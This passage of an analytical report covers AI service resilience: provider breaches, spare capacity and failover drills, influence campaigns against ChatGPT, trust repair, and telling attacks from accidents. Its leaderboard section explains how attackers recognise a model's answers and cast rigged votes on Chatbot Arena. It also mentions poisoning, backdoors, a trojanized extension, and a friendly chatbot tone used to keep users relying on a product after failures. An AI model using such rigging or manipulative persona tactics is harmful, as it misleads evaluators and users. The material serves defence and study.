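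- **Uber** had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks. An intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there on 7 October, the day after Fireworks began containing the breach. Uber heard about it on 9 October and cut the connection.
- **Cursor**, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of recorded programming sessions. Some recordings contained passwords, which eventually let the intruder put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026).
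- **Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents, learned of a problem on the evening of 2 November and had disconnected Fireworks by the next morning. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the company also switched off one feature and stopped running open models through Fireworks. Only on 6 November did Fireworks warn it that customer data might be involved.

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. The incidents were mainly thefts, but Cursor and Notion both stopped using Fireworks to run models, so they lost a supplier because of a breach of confidentiality. Notion was right not to wait for proof. But disconnecting quickly couldn't bring back data the intruder had already copied, so it is also important to give a provider as little data as possible.

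A replacement provider may have an incident at the same time. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI programmers that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident, so its customers needed a permanent replacement.

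### How much capacity to keep spare

Suppose a developer serves its model from three equal sites, each at 80% load. If one fails, the other two have to share its work:

80% × 3 / 2 = 120%

Losing one of the three sites therefore overloads the other two. If *n* equal sites each run at load *u* and *k* of them fail, the load on each survivor is *u* × *n*/(*n* − *k*). To keep this at or below 100%, *u* must be at most (*n* − *k*)/*n*. With three sites, the limit is 67% if one may fail and 33% if two may fail, as two did in the UAE.

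| Equal sites | Highest safe load if one may fail | Capacity needed, relative to peak demand | Highest safe load if two may fail | Capacity needed, relative to peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 times | Not possible | Not possible |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5 times | 33% | 3 times |
| 4 | 75% | 1.33 times | 50% | 2 times |
| 6 | 83% | 1.2 times | 67% | 1.5 times |

This table uses the load at the busiest hour, because an attacker can choose when to strike. Load should also include chip memory, which may fill up before the processors are fully busy. If the sites are unequal, the developer has to plan for losing the largest. With sites of 50, 30 and 20 units of capacity, only 50 units remain after the worst loss, so peak demand can't exceed half of the total capacity.

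Even 67% is too high in practice. When a site fails, customers' software retries failed requests, and the surviving sites must reprocess interrupted conversations from the beginning. If this temporarily adds 20% to demand, the limit for three sites falls to 67%/1.2, or about 56%.

A developer that can postpone some work needs less spare capacity. If three equal sites are each running at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other two can't handle a sixth of the total work. If at least a sixth of the work is overnight jobs, the developer can pause those and keep serving everyone else, leaving aside the extra demand from retries. Spare chips can also run research experiments until an emergency, which makes them much less wasteful, although a long emergency would then delay the next model.

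### More regions or more providers

Spare chips are expensive. Suppose that peak demand requires 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the price that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3. To survive the loss of one site, a developer with three sites needs 500 spare chips, which cost about $8.8 million a year. To survive the loss of two, it needs 2,000 spare chips, which cost about $35 million a year. With six sites, it could survive the loss of two with only 500 spare chips.

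But six sites give an attacker more places to break in, and each site needs a copy of the model's weights. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 6% with three sites and 11% with six. A developer mainly worried about theft or tampering may be safer with fewer, better-protected sites.

A distant second region with the same provider is usually the simplest protection against a strike, fire or local network fault. The software and accounts stay the same, and the slightly longer network delay matters less than it would for a payment system because users already wait several seconds for an answer. A second region doesn't help if a fault affects the provider everywhere, an attacker steals an administrator's account, or the operator decides to stop trusting the provider.

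A second provider covers those cases, as long as it doesn't rent machines from the first. Christian suggests that a company with its main systems on AWS in the Middle East could keep an emergency copy on Microsoft's or Google's cloud in Europe. This can be a lot of work for an AI developer. If the second provider uses a different kind of chip, the developer may need another version of its serving software and has to check that the model's answers are just as good. Its engineers also have to secure two sets of accounts.

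In either case, the developer has to reserve the chips in advance. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several data centers in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. Customers leaving a damaged region all look for replacement capacity at once, and advanced chips are scarce even normally. Capacity that a contract offers only "if available" shouldn't count as spare.

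A full copy of the service at a second provider would cost about $17.5 million a year in the example. A smaller copy, with 200 chips, would cost $3.5 million and could carry a fifth of peak traffic. That may be the best compromise for a developer that can't afford the full copy, because it could keep the highest-priority customers online while the developer looks for more machines. The developer should send some real traffic through the small copy every day, since it may otherwise stop working without anyone noticing.

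Training is harder to move because a large run needs many closely connected chips in one place. Few developers could keep a second training cluster idle, but they can save their progress. The 384 gigabytes needed to resume training a model the size of Olmo 3 are easy to copy to a distant site every day. Losing the data center would then destroy at most a day of training, although the run couldn't resume until the developer found another cluster. Customers' files, specially trained versions of the model and the original training data also need copies elsewhere, since AWS's customers permanently lost only what they had stored in one place.

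### Failover drills

*Failover* means moving work from a failed system to a spare one. After the July outage, OpenAI said that it would expand its tests of regional failures and of recovery afterwards, but it didn't publish a standard for passing them. A developer can set its own, starting with easy drills and making them harder:

1. Restore a copy of the service and its data in another region, using only what is stored outside the first one.
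2. Move all traffic away from one site at a quiet hour, with the staff warned in advance.
3. Cut off a site without warning the engineers on duty. Block its administrator accounts, login service and status page too, since a real failure might take them down.
4. Cut off a whole provider as though an intruder controlled it. Cancel every key it holds, and check that the old keys no longer work. David recommends practising this.
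5. Bring the lost site back and return its traffic in stages.

A drill at a quiet hour is a weak test of capacity. If three sites are each at 40% load, losing one raises the others to only 60%, so the drill succeeds even though the same failure at 80% would overload them. The developer can add harmless test requests until the load matches the busiest hour. It should also set a stopping point in advance, such as 2% of real requests failing, so that the drill doesn't itself cause a long outage.

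The standard for passing should be in writing before the drill starts. The limits below are invented, and a service used in emergencies would need stricter ones.

| What to measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time until all traffic has moved | Under 10 minutes |
| Failed requests from priority customers after that | Under 1% |
| Wait for the first word of an answer | No more than twice the usual wait |
| Highest load on any surviving site, including memory | Under 90% |
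| Customer data lost | No more than the last 5 minutes |
| Answers to a fixed set of test questions | As good as at the main site |
| Safety filters, access limits and logs | All working at the spare site |
| Return of traffic to the repaired site | No second outage |

By this standard, OpenAI would have failed on 23 July on speed alone, since its engineers took 65 minutes to start moving traffic. It would also have failed when traffic returned. This stage is easy to leave out of a drill because everyone thinks the emergency is over. The developer should include the provider's staff in this part of the drill and agree beforehand who can raise network limits or adjust the flood protection.

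The engineers on duty should run the drill from the written instructions, without help from the people who designed the system. If somebody has to improvise a repair, the drill has failed, even if customers noticed nothing, because that person might be unavailable next time. A few passes aren't strong evidence that the plan is reliable, since a plan that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. The developer should repeat the drills, vary which site fails, and run one again after any major change to its suppliers or software.

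## Protecting user trust against false claims and induced failures

A service can survive the loss of a data center and still lose customers who think it is unsafe. Trust in a product is people's willingness to rely on it even though it might fail them. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026) defines trust similarly, as accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations of somebody else.

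People are often bad at judging whether a product deserves their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot. In its first few conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, though the researchers concluded that the two chatbots were equally persuasive.

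Users can therefore keep trusting a developer, at least for a while, after its product gets worse, or lose trust even though the product is as good as before. An adversary has three ways to reduce trust without reducing quality: spreading false claims about the product, provoking real failures and publicising them, or manipulating the ratings that customers use to compare models.

### False posts about ChatGPT

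OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an attempt to spread false claims. The company banned two groups of ChatGPT users who probably worked from the People's Republic of China (PRC). They wrote their requests in Chinese, and they hid their location because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there.

The first group probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. It posed as ordinary Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. The second group produced cartoons and comments criticizing American tariffs and technology policy. Its requests used terms typical of China's police system, and one user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese expression for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not determine which institution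 the second group belonged to.

A separate set of fake accounts on X began claiming in late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. None of them seems to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to link them to the second group by their behaviour:

- They repeatedly interacted with the second group's accounts on X and amplified them. In one case, they reposted a message that a banned user had written with ChatGPT, about American spies hacking mobile networks.
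- Accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Every account that quoted it appeared to be fake.
- Those accounts all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all without any prompting from OpenAI.

This is good evidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. The evidence that the Chinese group ran them is weaker, because a hired network could promote several clients' messages. OpenAI says only that they were "likely" part of the same network. It also noticed that one account had shared images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but acknowledged that this didn't prove a connection.

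Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and no genuine account with a large following repeated the claim about stolen data. OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. Category One means that the activity stayed on one platform and did not reach other communities.

OpenAI compares the posts to a 2022 campaign against companies that threatened China's dominance in rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. Fake accounts from a network known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge attacked the Australian company Lynas over its plan to build a processing plant in Texas. They later targeted Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant concluded that the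 campaign aimed to damage competitors' reputations.

In both cases, the industry was a priority in China's national plans. That makes a commercial or strategic motive plausible for the ChatGPT posts too, but it isn't evidence of who wrote them.

OpenAI was both the target of these posts and the main source of information about them. Only OpenAI could see what the banned users had typed, and it has an interest in portraying its critics as foreign agents. It calls the claims about stolen data "entirely false" but describes no check or outside review that would let a reader confirm this. However, its account is not especially self-serving, since it reports that the campaigns failed and calls the debate about AI infrastructure legitimate.

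### Criticism that is not an attack

Many Americans dislike data centers independently of any Chinese influence. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed building them in their own communities. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cites a Harvard/MIT poll in which only 32% were opposed, so the level of opposition may depend on the question asked. According to The Next Web (2026), local opposition in 2025 blocked or delayed dozens of projects, together worth more than $150 billion. The complaint about electricity also has a factual basis. TechSpot cites a Bloomberg finding that prices had risen by as much as 267% in areas near data centers.

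Some politicians and industry groups nevertheless blame China for the opposition to data centers. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), published days before OpenAI's report, quoted the head of one such group asking Congress to investigate foreign interference. A Greenpeace researcher replied that companies cite "outside agitators" to avoid legitimate criticism. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that reports like OpenAI's would reinforce the claim that China is to blame, whatever they concluded. Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted that China was funding protests, and thought any interference was probably only adding to existing tensions.

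A developer that treats criticism as an attack will mostly accuse honest people. Suppose a product receives 10,000 complaints, 50 of which are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fake complaints and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones will flag 45 fake complaints and 199 real ones, so more than four in five accusations would be wrong. The developer would also lose its best source of information about faults that benchmarks miss.

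It should therefore check whether a claim is true before asking who is making it. The data center campaign linked to genuine news stories, so exposing the fake accounts did not refute those stories.

| | Real person | Fake or coordinated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Fix the fault and say so | Fix the fault, and separately report the accounts to the platform |
| **False claim** | Correct the mistake with evidence | Report the accounts, and answer the claim only as widely as it has spread |

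### How people react to mistakes

Research on trust in machines usually starts from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people forecast how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same pattern held across five studies with 2,367 participants in total.

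Later results are more mixed. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) notes that reactions depend on factors such as the task, the user's experience and whether the user can check the answer. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a fairly mild response. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Each participant then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it succeeded.

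Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If people had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between one failure and five, bids fell by $0.06 while the tool's value fell by $0.20. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good request, which would explain the low bids for the best tool. Still, these bids don't suggest that people abandon AI at the first mistake.

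Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The bids were $0.23 and $0.25, too close to show a real difference. If that holds more widely, a ridiculous mistake on a simple question may embarrass a developer without reducing use much more than an ordinary mistake would. The experiment measured bids for small prizes, though, and a bank choosing a supplier may care more about ridicule.

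Jones and colleagues' results help reconcile these findings. Their participants trusted the chatbot highly at first, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people that evidence after every forecast. Most chatbot users don't get such evidence, so a failure may do little harm to trust until somebody points it out.

### Provoked failures

An adversary who wants to undermine users' trust in a model has a reason to look for failures and publicise them. He might use a backdoor he planted himself, or cause a safety classifier to refuse honest users' questions, but often he only needs to send many requests. If a model gives an absurd answer once in 10,000 requests, 50,000 requests will produce about five. His screenshots of those answers are genuine, but they leave out the other 49,995 or so.

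The developer can't call such a failure fake, but it can reproduce the failure, fix the cause if possible, and publish how often it occurs in ordinary use. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 representative tests without a failure. It still shouldn't call the fault negligible, because at that rate a service that gives ten million answers a day would produce 1,000 failures daily.

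Publishing the rate won't persuade everybody. People in the 2015 experiments rejected a model even after seeing it outperform them. But the rate and the repair are useful whether a rival, a journalist or a safety researcher found the failure, so the developer can start work on the repair without knowing that person's motive.

### What wins trust back

Experiments on repairing trust usually expose people to a machine that fails and then apologises or explains. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. Its advice conflicted with what they already knew, and it then blamed either itself or the user for not giving enough information. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that apologised and showed a sad face after each failure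 in two construction tasks.

| Machine | Trust before failure | After failure | After repair | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doctor | 5.35 | 3.19 | 3.88 | 32% |
| Robot delivering materials | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Robot gathering information | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

In all three cases, people regained less than half of the trust they had lost. With the AI doctor, some of that recovery may not have come from the verbal repair. Every participant saw some attempt at repair, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without one.

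Average trust was slightly higher when the AI doctor accepted blame for a failure (3.99) than when it blamed the user (3.77). This difference came entirely from the version that looked like a plain chat window. When the AI doctor had a human appearance, trust was just as high when it blamed the user. Developers would still be unwise to blame users, since customers can tell each other who was at fault.

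Explanations seem to help restore trust at first, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust recovered to 7.89 with an explanation and 6.21 without one. For *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 people in South Korea three rounds of investment advice. Trust fell sharply when the second round's advice was wrong, and some participants then read about the cause of the error and the system's limits. Han and Ko report that explanations significantly improved recovery. But the two groups, which had started with almost equal trust, were almost equal again by the third round, averaging 4.75 with an explanation and 4.73 without one. Both groups trusted the adviser more than they had at the start, so another round of advice appears to have restored trust about as much as the explanation did.

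*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about which apology suited a hallucination, where a model invents a fact.

Users can also keep trusting a system for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mou and colleagues had 132 students invest virtual money on the advice of a chatbot that spoke either as a friend or as a servant. Researchers secretly wrote the chatbot's messages. Both versions led to losses in the fourth and sixth rounds, but students entrusted more money to the friendly one and kept their investments steadier after the losses. A developer could use a friendlier tone to keep users relying on a product after a failure without improving it.

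*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on robots that reviews earlier experiments, reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at repairing trust as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise does more damage than a simpler response would have done. After an outage, a developer should therefore describe the repairs it has finished and rarely promise that the problem will never happen again.

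### Rigging a public ranking

Many customers look at public rankings before choosing a model. The best known, Chatbot Arena, shows a user two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. It then fits a rating to each model so that the ratings match the votes as closely as possible. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

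A model with a 400-point lead over another wins 91% of the time, but with a five-point lead it wins only 50.7%. Two models can therefore swap places in the ranking even though hardly any user could tell them apart.

The models' names stay hidden until after the vote, which is supposed to prevent cheating. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this with 22 models and found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated hostile voting on a private copy of the ranking, using real past votes, and needed 557 votes to push the top model down one place. The attacker had to start about 35,000 comparisons to cast those votes, because the chosen model appears in few comparisons.

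Six of the eight one-place moves that the paper lists among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125, although the paper says that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000. Models near the bottom of the ranking were easier to move because they had fewer votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. All the ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two models can change the rating of a third. If B loses to C, B's rating falls, and A's earlier victories over B count for less. An attacker can therefore use every comparison, including the roughly 99% in which his chosen model doesn't appear. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to change a model's rank. In one demonstration with about 27,000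 new votes, a model rose 15 places instead of the one it would have risen with honest voting.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which model ranks first, even when no one has cheated. Rankings for images, web design and search were similarly sensitive.

A developer would find it easier to promote its own model than to demote a competitor's, because it can record everything its own model writes and look for matches. Promoting its own model may also move the competitor down a place. As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking, so all of these figures describe what an attacker could do.

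### Making false votes expensive

The operators of a ranking can't stop a rich attacker from hiring people to vote, but they can raise the price. The 2025 leaderboard study divides the attacker's cost into three parts:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the model

Without defences, an attacker needs one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the attack costs about $440, which is what the researchers spent building their recognition software. The table shows how much defences would add to that cost for an attacker who has to start 35,000 comparisons. The account prices and limits are invented.

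| Defence | Added cost | Effect on honest voters |
|---|---|---|
| Login, with 100 comparisons per $1 account | $350 | Some won't vote without anonymity |
| Login, with 10 comparisons per $1 account | $3,500 | Keen users soon reach the limit |
| Phone check, with 10 comparisons per $5 account | $17,500 | Excludes people who won't give a number |
| Ignoring questions that someone has already used | $77,000 | Common questions stop counting |

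The last figure is based on the study's estimate that preparing for each new question costs $2.20. This defence is the most effective here, except against a developer that can recognise its own model's answers to any question. The study suggests limiting each user to roughly the number of comparisons a median honest user makes, which would restrict about half of honest users.

Operators can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. In experiments, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered ratings exposed the second group but made the ranking less accurate. The test was set to flag 1% of honest users, so it would wrongly flag about 1,000 out of 100,000 honest voters. Reducing the weight of suspicious votes would harm these users less than banning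 them.

Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and further checks for human users when the study appeared. A developer can't impose such measures on a ranking it doesn't run, but it can ask the operators to publish the margin of error beside each rank. It can also investigate a sudden fall in rank by having paid reviewers repeat a sample of the comparisons, and give customers test results on the kind of work they do.

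### When a denial spreads the rumour

Many people who read a denial will be hearing the accusation for the first time. Let *h* be the share of an announcement's readers who have already heard the rumour, *p* the share of those whom the denial reassures, and *s* the share of everyone else whom it makes suspicious. The denial does more good than harm if

*hp* > (1 − *h*)*s*, or *h* > *s* / (*p* + *s*)

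Suppose, for illustration, that the denial reassures half of the people who had heard the rumour and worries 2% of the rest. The denial is then worth making once about 4% of its readers have heard the rumour. If a developer emails a million customers when only 500 have heard it, the email will reassure 250 and worry about 20,000. If 200,000 have heard it, the email will reassure 100,000 and worry 16,000. A developer would have to estimate its own values, perhaps by showing a draft to a small group. A rumour that is growing quickly justifies speaking sooner, because many readers would otherwise hear it first from someone else.

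By this reasoning, OpenAI was right if it made no general announcement about the fake posts while almost nobody was reading them. Its June report probably brought the accusation to far more people than the posts had. But the report's readers saw the accusation presented as a failed hoax, which should be less damaging, and the report gave other companies something to look out for.

When a rumour is small, the developer can limit its replies to the places where people are asking about it. It should also give support staff an agreed answer and call large customers. In the earlier hypothetical case of forged screenshots, two customers suspended their contracts, so the developer should have spoken to both within hours, even if it said nothing in public. A wider statement makes sense once the claim reaches a second platform, a journalist or an account with a large following.

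A quick denial is dangerous if nobody has checked the facts. The first message can say what the company is investigating and when it will report back. The next should give outsiders something they can test:

1. Ask for a sample of the supposedly stolen data and compare it with real records. Invented customer records, planted in each database in advance, make this easier, because they should appear nowhere else. If one turns up in the sample, the leak is probably real.
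2. State which systems and dates the investigators examined, and which they have not.
3. Let an outside auditor inspect the private logs and publish its conclusion.
4. Put the statement on a page that readers know belongs to the company and that doesn't depend on the system under suspicion.

Outside auditors are most useful when only the developer can see what happened, as was the case with OpenAI. Mou and colleagues list third-party certification among the safeguards that reduce perceived risk. But an audit covers only certain systems up to a certain date, so a certificate issued last year can't rule out a breach last week. The developer also pays the auditor, and if several developers share one, a failure by that auditor can damage all their reputations. It is best to agree on the auditor, its access and its right to publish unfavourable findings before there is a rumour to investigate.

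### Why hiding a true failure costs more

If a developer denies an accusation that turns out to be true, the denial becomes a second problem. Mou and colleagues distinguish failures of competence, where someone lacked the ability to do better, from failures of integrity, such as deliberate dishonesty. They note that apologies usually work for the first and may backfire for the second. A developer that hides an outage or a leak adds a failure of integrity to what was a failure of competence. In some of the experiments that *WSM-Aware HRI* reviews, denial left people with less trust than making no attempt to repair it. Those experiments involved robots, so they are only indirect evidence about companies.

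Concealment can still look tempting. Suppose that admitting a leak would lose a developer 5% of its customers, while a cover-up that came to light would lose it 20%. The cover-up saves customers on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If 20 people know about the leak and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

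The expected loss is then 6.6%, not counting legal penalties or the harm to customers who could have changed their passwords. Discovery would also make people less likely to believe the company's next denial, even if it is true, which would make future rumours easier to spread.

A useful incident report states what happened and when, who was affected, what the company has fixed, what it still doesn't know, and when it will say more. OpenAI's account of its July outage gave most of this, with times to the minute, but left out why the flood protection switched on. Fireworks and Mercor did worse. Fireworks was late to warn Notion, and Mercor's notice misdescribed the software involved, which gives readers some reason to doubt the rest of the notice.

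Reports can alert attackers to a weakness and give rivals material for advertisements. A developer can withhold technical details until it has fixed the fault, as long as it promptly tells customers what they need to know to protect themselves. It should also report small failures, because customers who have seen a developer admit to minor faults that nobody else had noticed have better grounds to believe it when it denies a major one.

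## Telling attacks from accidents, recovering, and setting priorities

When a service fails or a model gets worse, the developer often can't tell at first whether someone caused it deliberately. AI services fail by accident so often that even suspicious evidence usually has an innocent explanation.

Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counts the days on which a service gets more than ten times its median number of user complaints. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

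These counts probably exaggerate how much worse Claude was than the others. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude drew almost no complaints in early 2025. If Ookla's median includes those months, Claude could easily pass ten times its median once it had many more users. With its April 2026 median of 1,166 complaints a day, ChatGPT would need more than 11,000 in a day to do the same. Claude's bad days clustered around surges in demand, new releases and general instability, but complaints alone can't show whether an attacker was involved.

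Studies of engineers' records also point to ordinary causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, serving software and operations. None of the four categories is specific to attacks, so the study doesn't measure how common attacks are.

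### Accidents that looked like sabotage

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Wrong servers:** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go astray. Their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had much worse results than others.
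- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- **Lost words:** New code exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips. The model sometimes couldn't choose the most likely next word.

An investigator could easily have suspected sabotage. The third bug appeared and disappeared depending on what else the chip was doing and whether debugging tools were on, as malware designed to evade inspection might. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

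Anthropic admits that its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since developed more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the live service.

Quality fell again in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes Anthropic made to its products. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which, together with other changes to the instructions, made the model worse at programming. Several human and automated reviews had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid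 it from staff. A wider set of tests later showed that the instruction to write less had lowered one score by 3%.

Outsiders' records were useful here. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms it describes closely match the ones she found.

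In both years the models were sound, and the faults were in the software around them. A developer that hears its model has got worse should therefore run the same weights on a separate, trusted setup before suspecting the training data.

An outage can also be mistaken for an attack. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains why the company's engineers first thought a flood of hostile traffic had hit them. The network kept recovering and failing again, the status page went down at the same time even though it ran on entirely separate systems, and there had recently been several very large attacks.

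In fact, a change to a database had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sent to all its machines, and their software couldn't load it. The database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes a good one and sometimes a bad one, which explains the brief recoveries. The status page had failed by coincidence. The best clue was in the record of changes. Cloudflare had altered the database at 11:05, and the first errors reached customers at 11:28.

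### What suspicious evidence is worth

Suppose that one in 200 of a developer's serious failures is an attack. Engineers find a clue that appears in half of attacks and in 5% of accidents, so it is ten times likelier in an attack. Out of 2,000 failures, 10 would be attacks and 1,990 would be accidents. The clue would appear in 5 of the attacks and about 100 of the accidents:

5 / (5 + 99.5) = 4.8%

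The chance of an attack has risen from 0.5% to about 5%, so an accident is still much likelier. This is an example of *Bayes' rule*, which is easiest to apply using odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't):

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue in an attack / chance of the clue in an accident)

Here, 1/199 × 10 = 10/199, which is again 4.8%.

The one in 200 is invented, because no developer seems to have published a real figure. Telecommunications has one. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, counted 188 major incidents in Europe, of which 15, or 8%, were malicious. System failures caused 60%. Cut cables were the main technical cause of the malicious incidents, so the figure may be a poor guide to AI services, but it shows how much the starting rate matters:

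| Share of failures that are attacks | After a clue 10 times likelier in an attack | After two such independent clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (invented) | 4.8% | 33% |
| 8% (European telecoms) | 46% | 90% |

The last column applies only if the clues are independent. Ten complaints about one slow server count as little more than one clue. Outages that start close together also may not share a cause. On 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began failing about seven minutes apart, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found nothing in the companies' status reports to establish a shared cause.

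A 5% chance that an incident is an attack is enough to justify cheap precautions. If lacking the logs after an attack would cost $500,000, copying them is worth 5% of that, or $25,000, even if the copy costs $2,000. But 5% is far too low to justify accusing anyone. Blocking traffic on a weak suspicion can make an accident worse, as automatic flood protection did during OpenAI's outage in July 2026.

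A careful attacker will choose damage that looks like an ordinary fault. The symptoms are then about as likely under an attack as under an accident, so studying them barely changes the estimated probability of an attack. To distinguish the two, engineers need evidence about how the fault arose.

### Evidence that separates attacks from accidents

| Target | Points towards an attack | Points towards an accident or honest complaint | Shows little |
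|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Unrelated websites publish the same odd text within days, or show it only to crawlers | The bad text arrived when the team changed a filter or source | The model is wrong about one subject |
| Training | The code that ran differs from the approved version, or part of the log is missing | The fault stays with one machine when the job moves | The fault comes and goes |
| Serving | New accounts with shared payment details keep the chips' memory full | The trouble starts just after an update and ends when engineers undo it | Another company's service fails on the same day |
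| Rumours | New accounts post the same claim within hours, and the "stolen" records match no real ones | Established customers describe the same fault in their own words, and the logs agree | The claim spreads quickly |

Undoing recent changes is usually the quickest test, but it can't rule out an insider. If undoing an update fixes the problem, engineers still have to ask who wrote the update, whether the reviewer saw the version that ran, and whether the faulty part had any plausible innocent purpose.

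Tracing a fault to particular training data is harder because few developers keep the necessary records. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that methods for identifying a poisoner in *federated learning*, where many parties train one model together, typically need stored *gradients*, the weight changes computed from each batch of data. If a model looks up documents while answering, investigators can trace a bad answer to the documents it found. Neither method works for a programming model that doesn't look up documents and whose developer kept no gradients.

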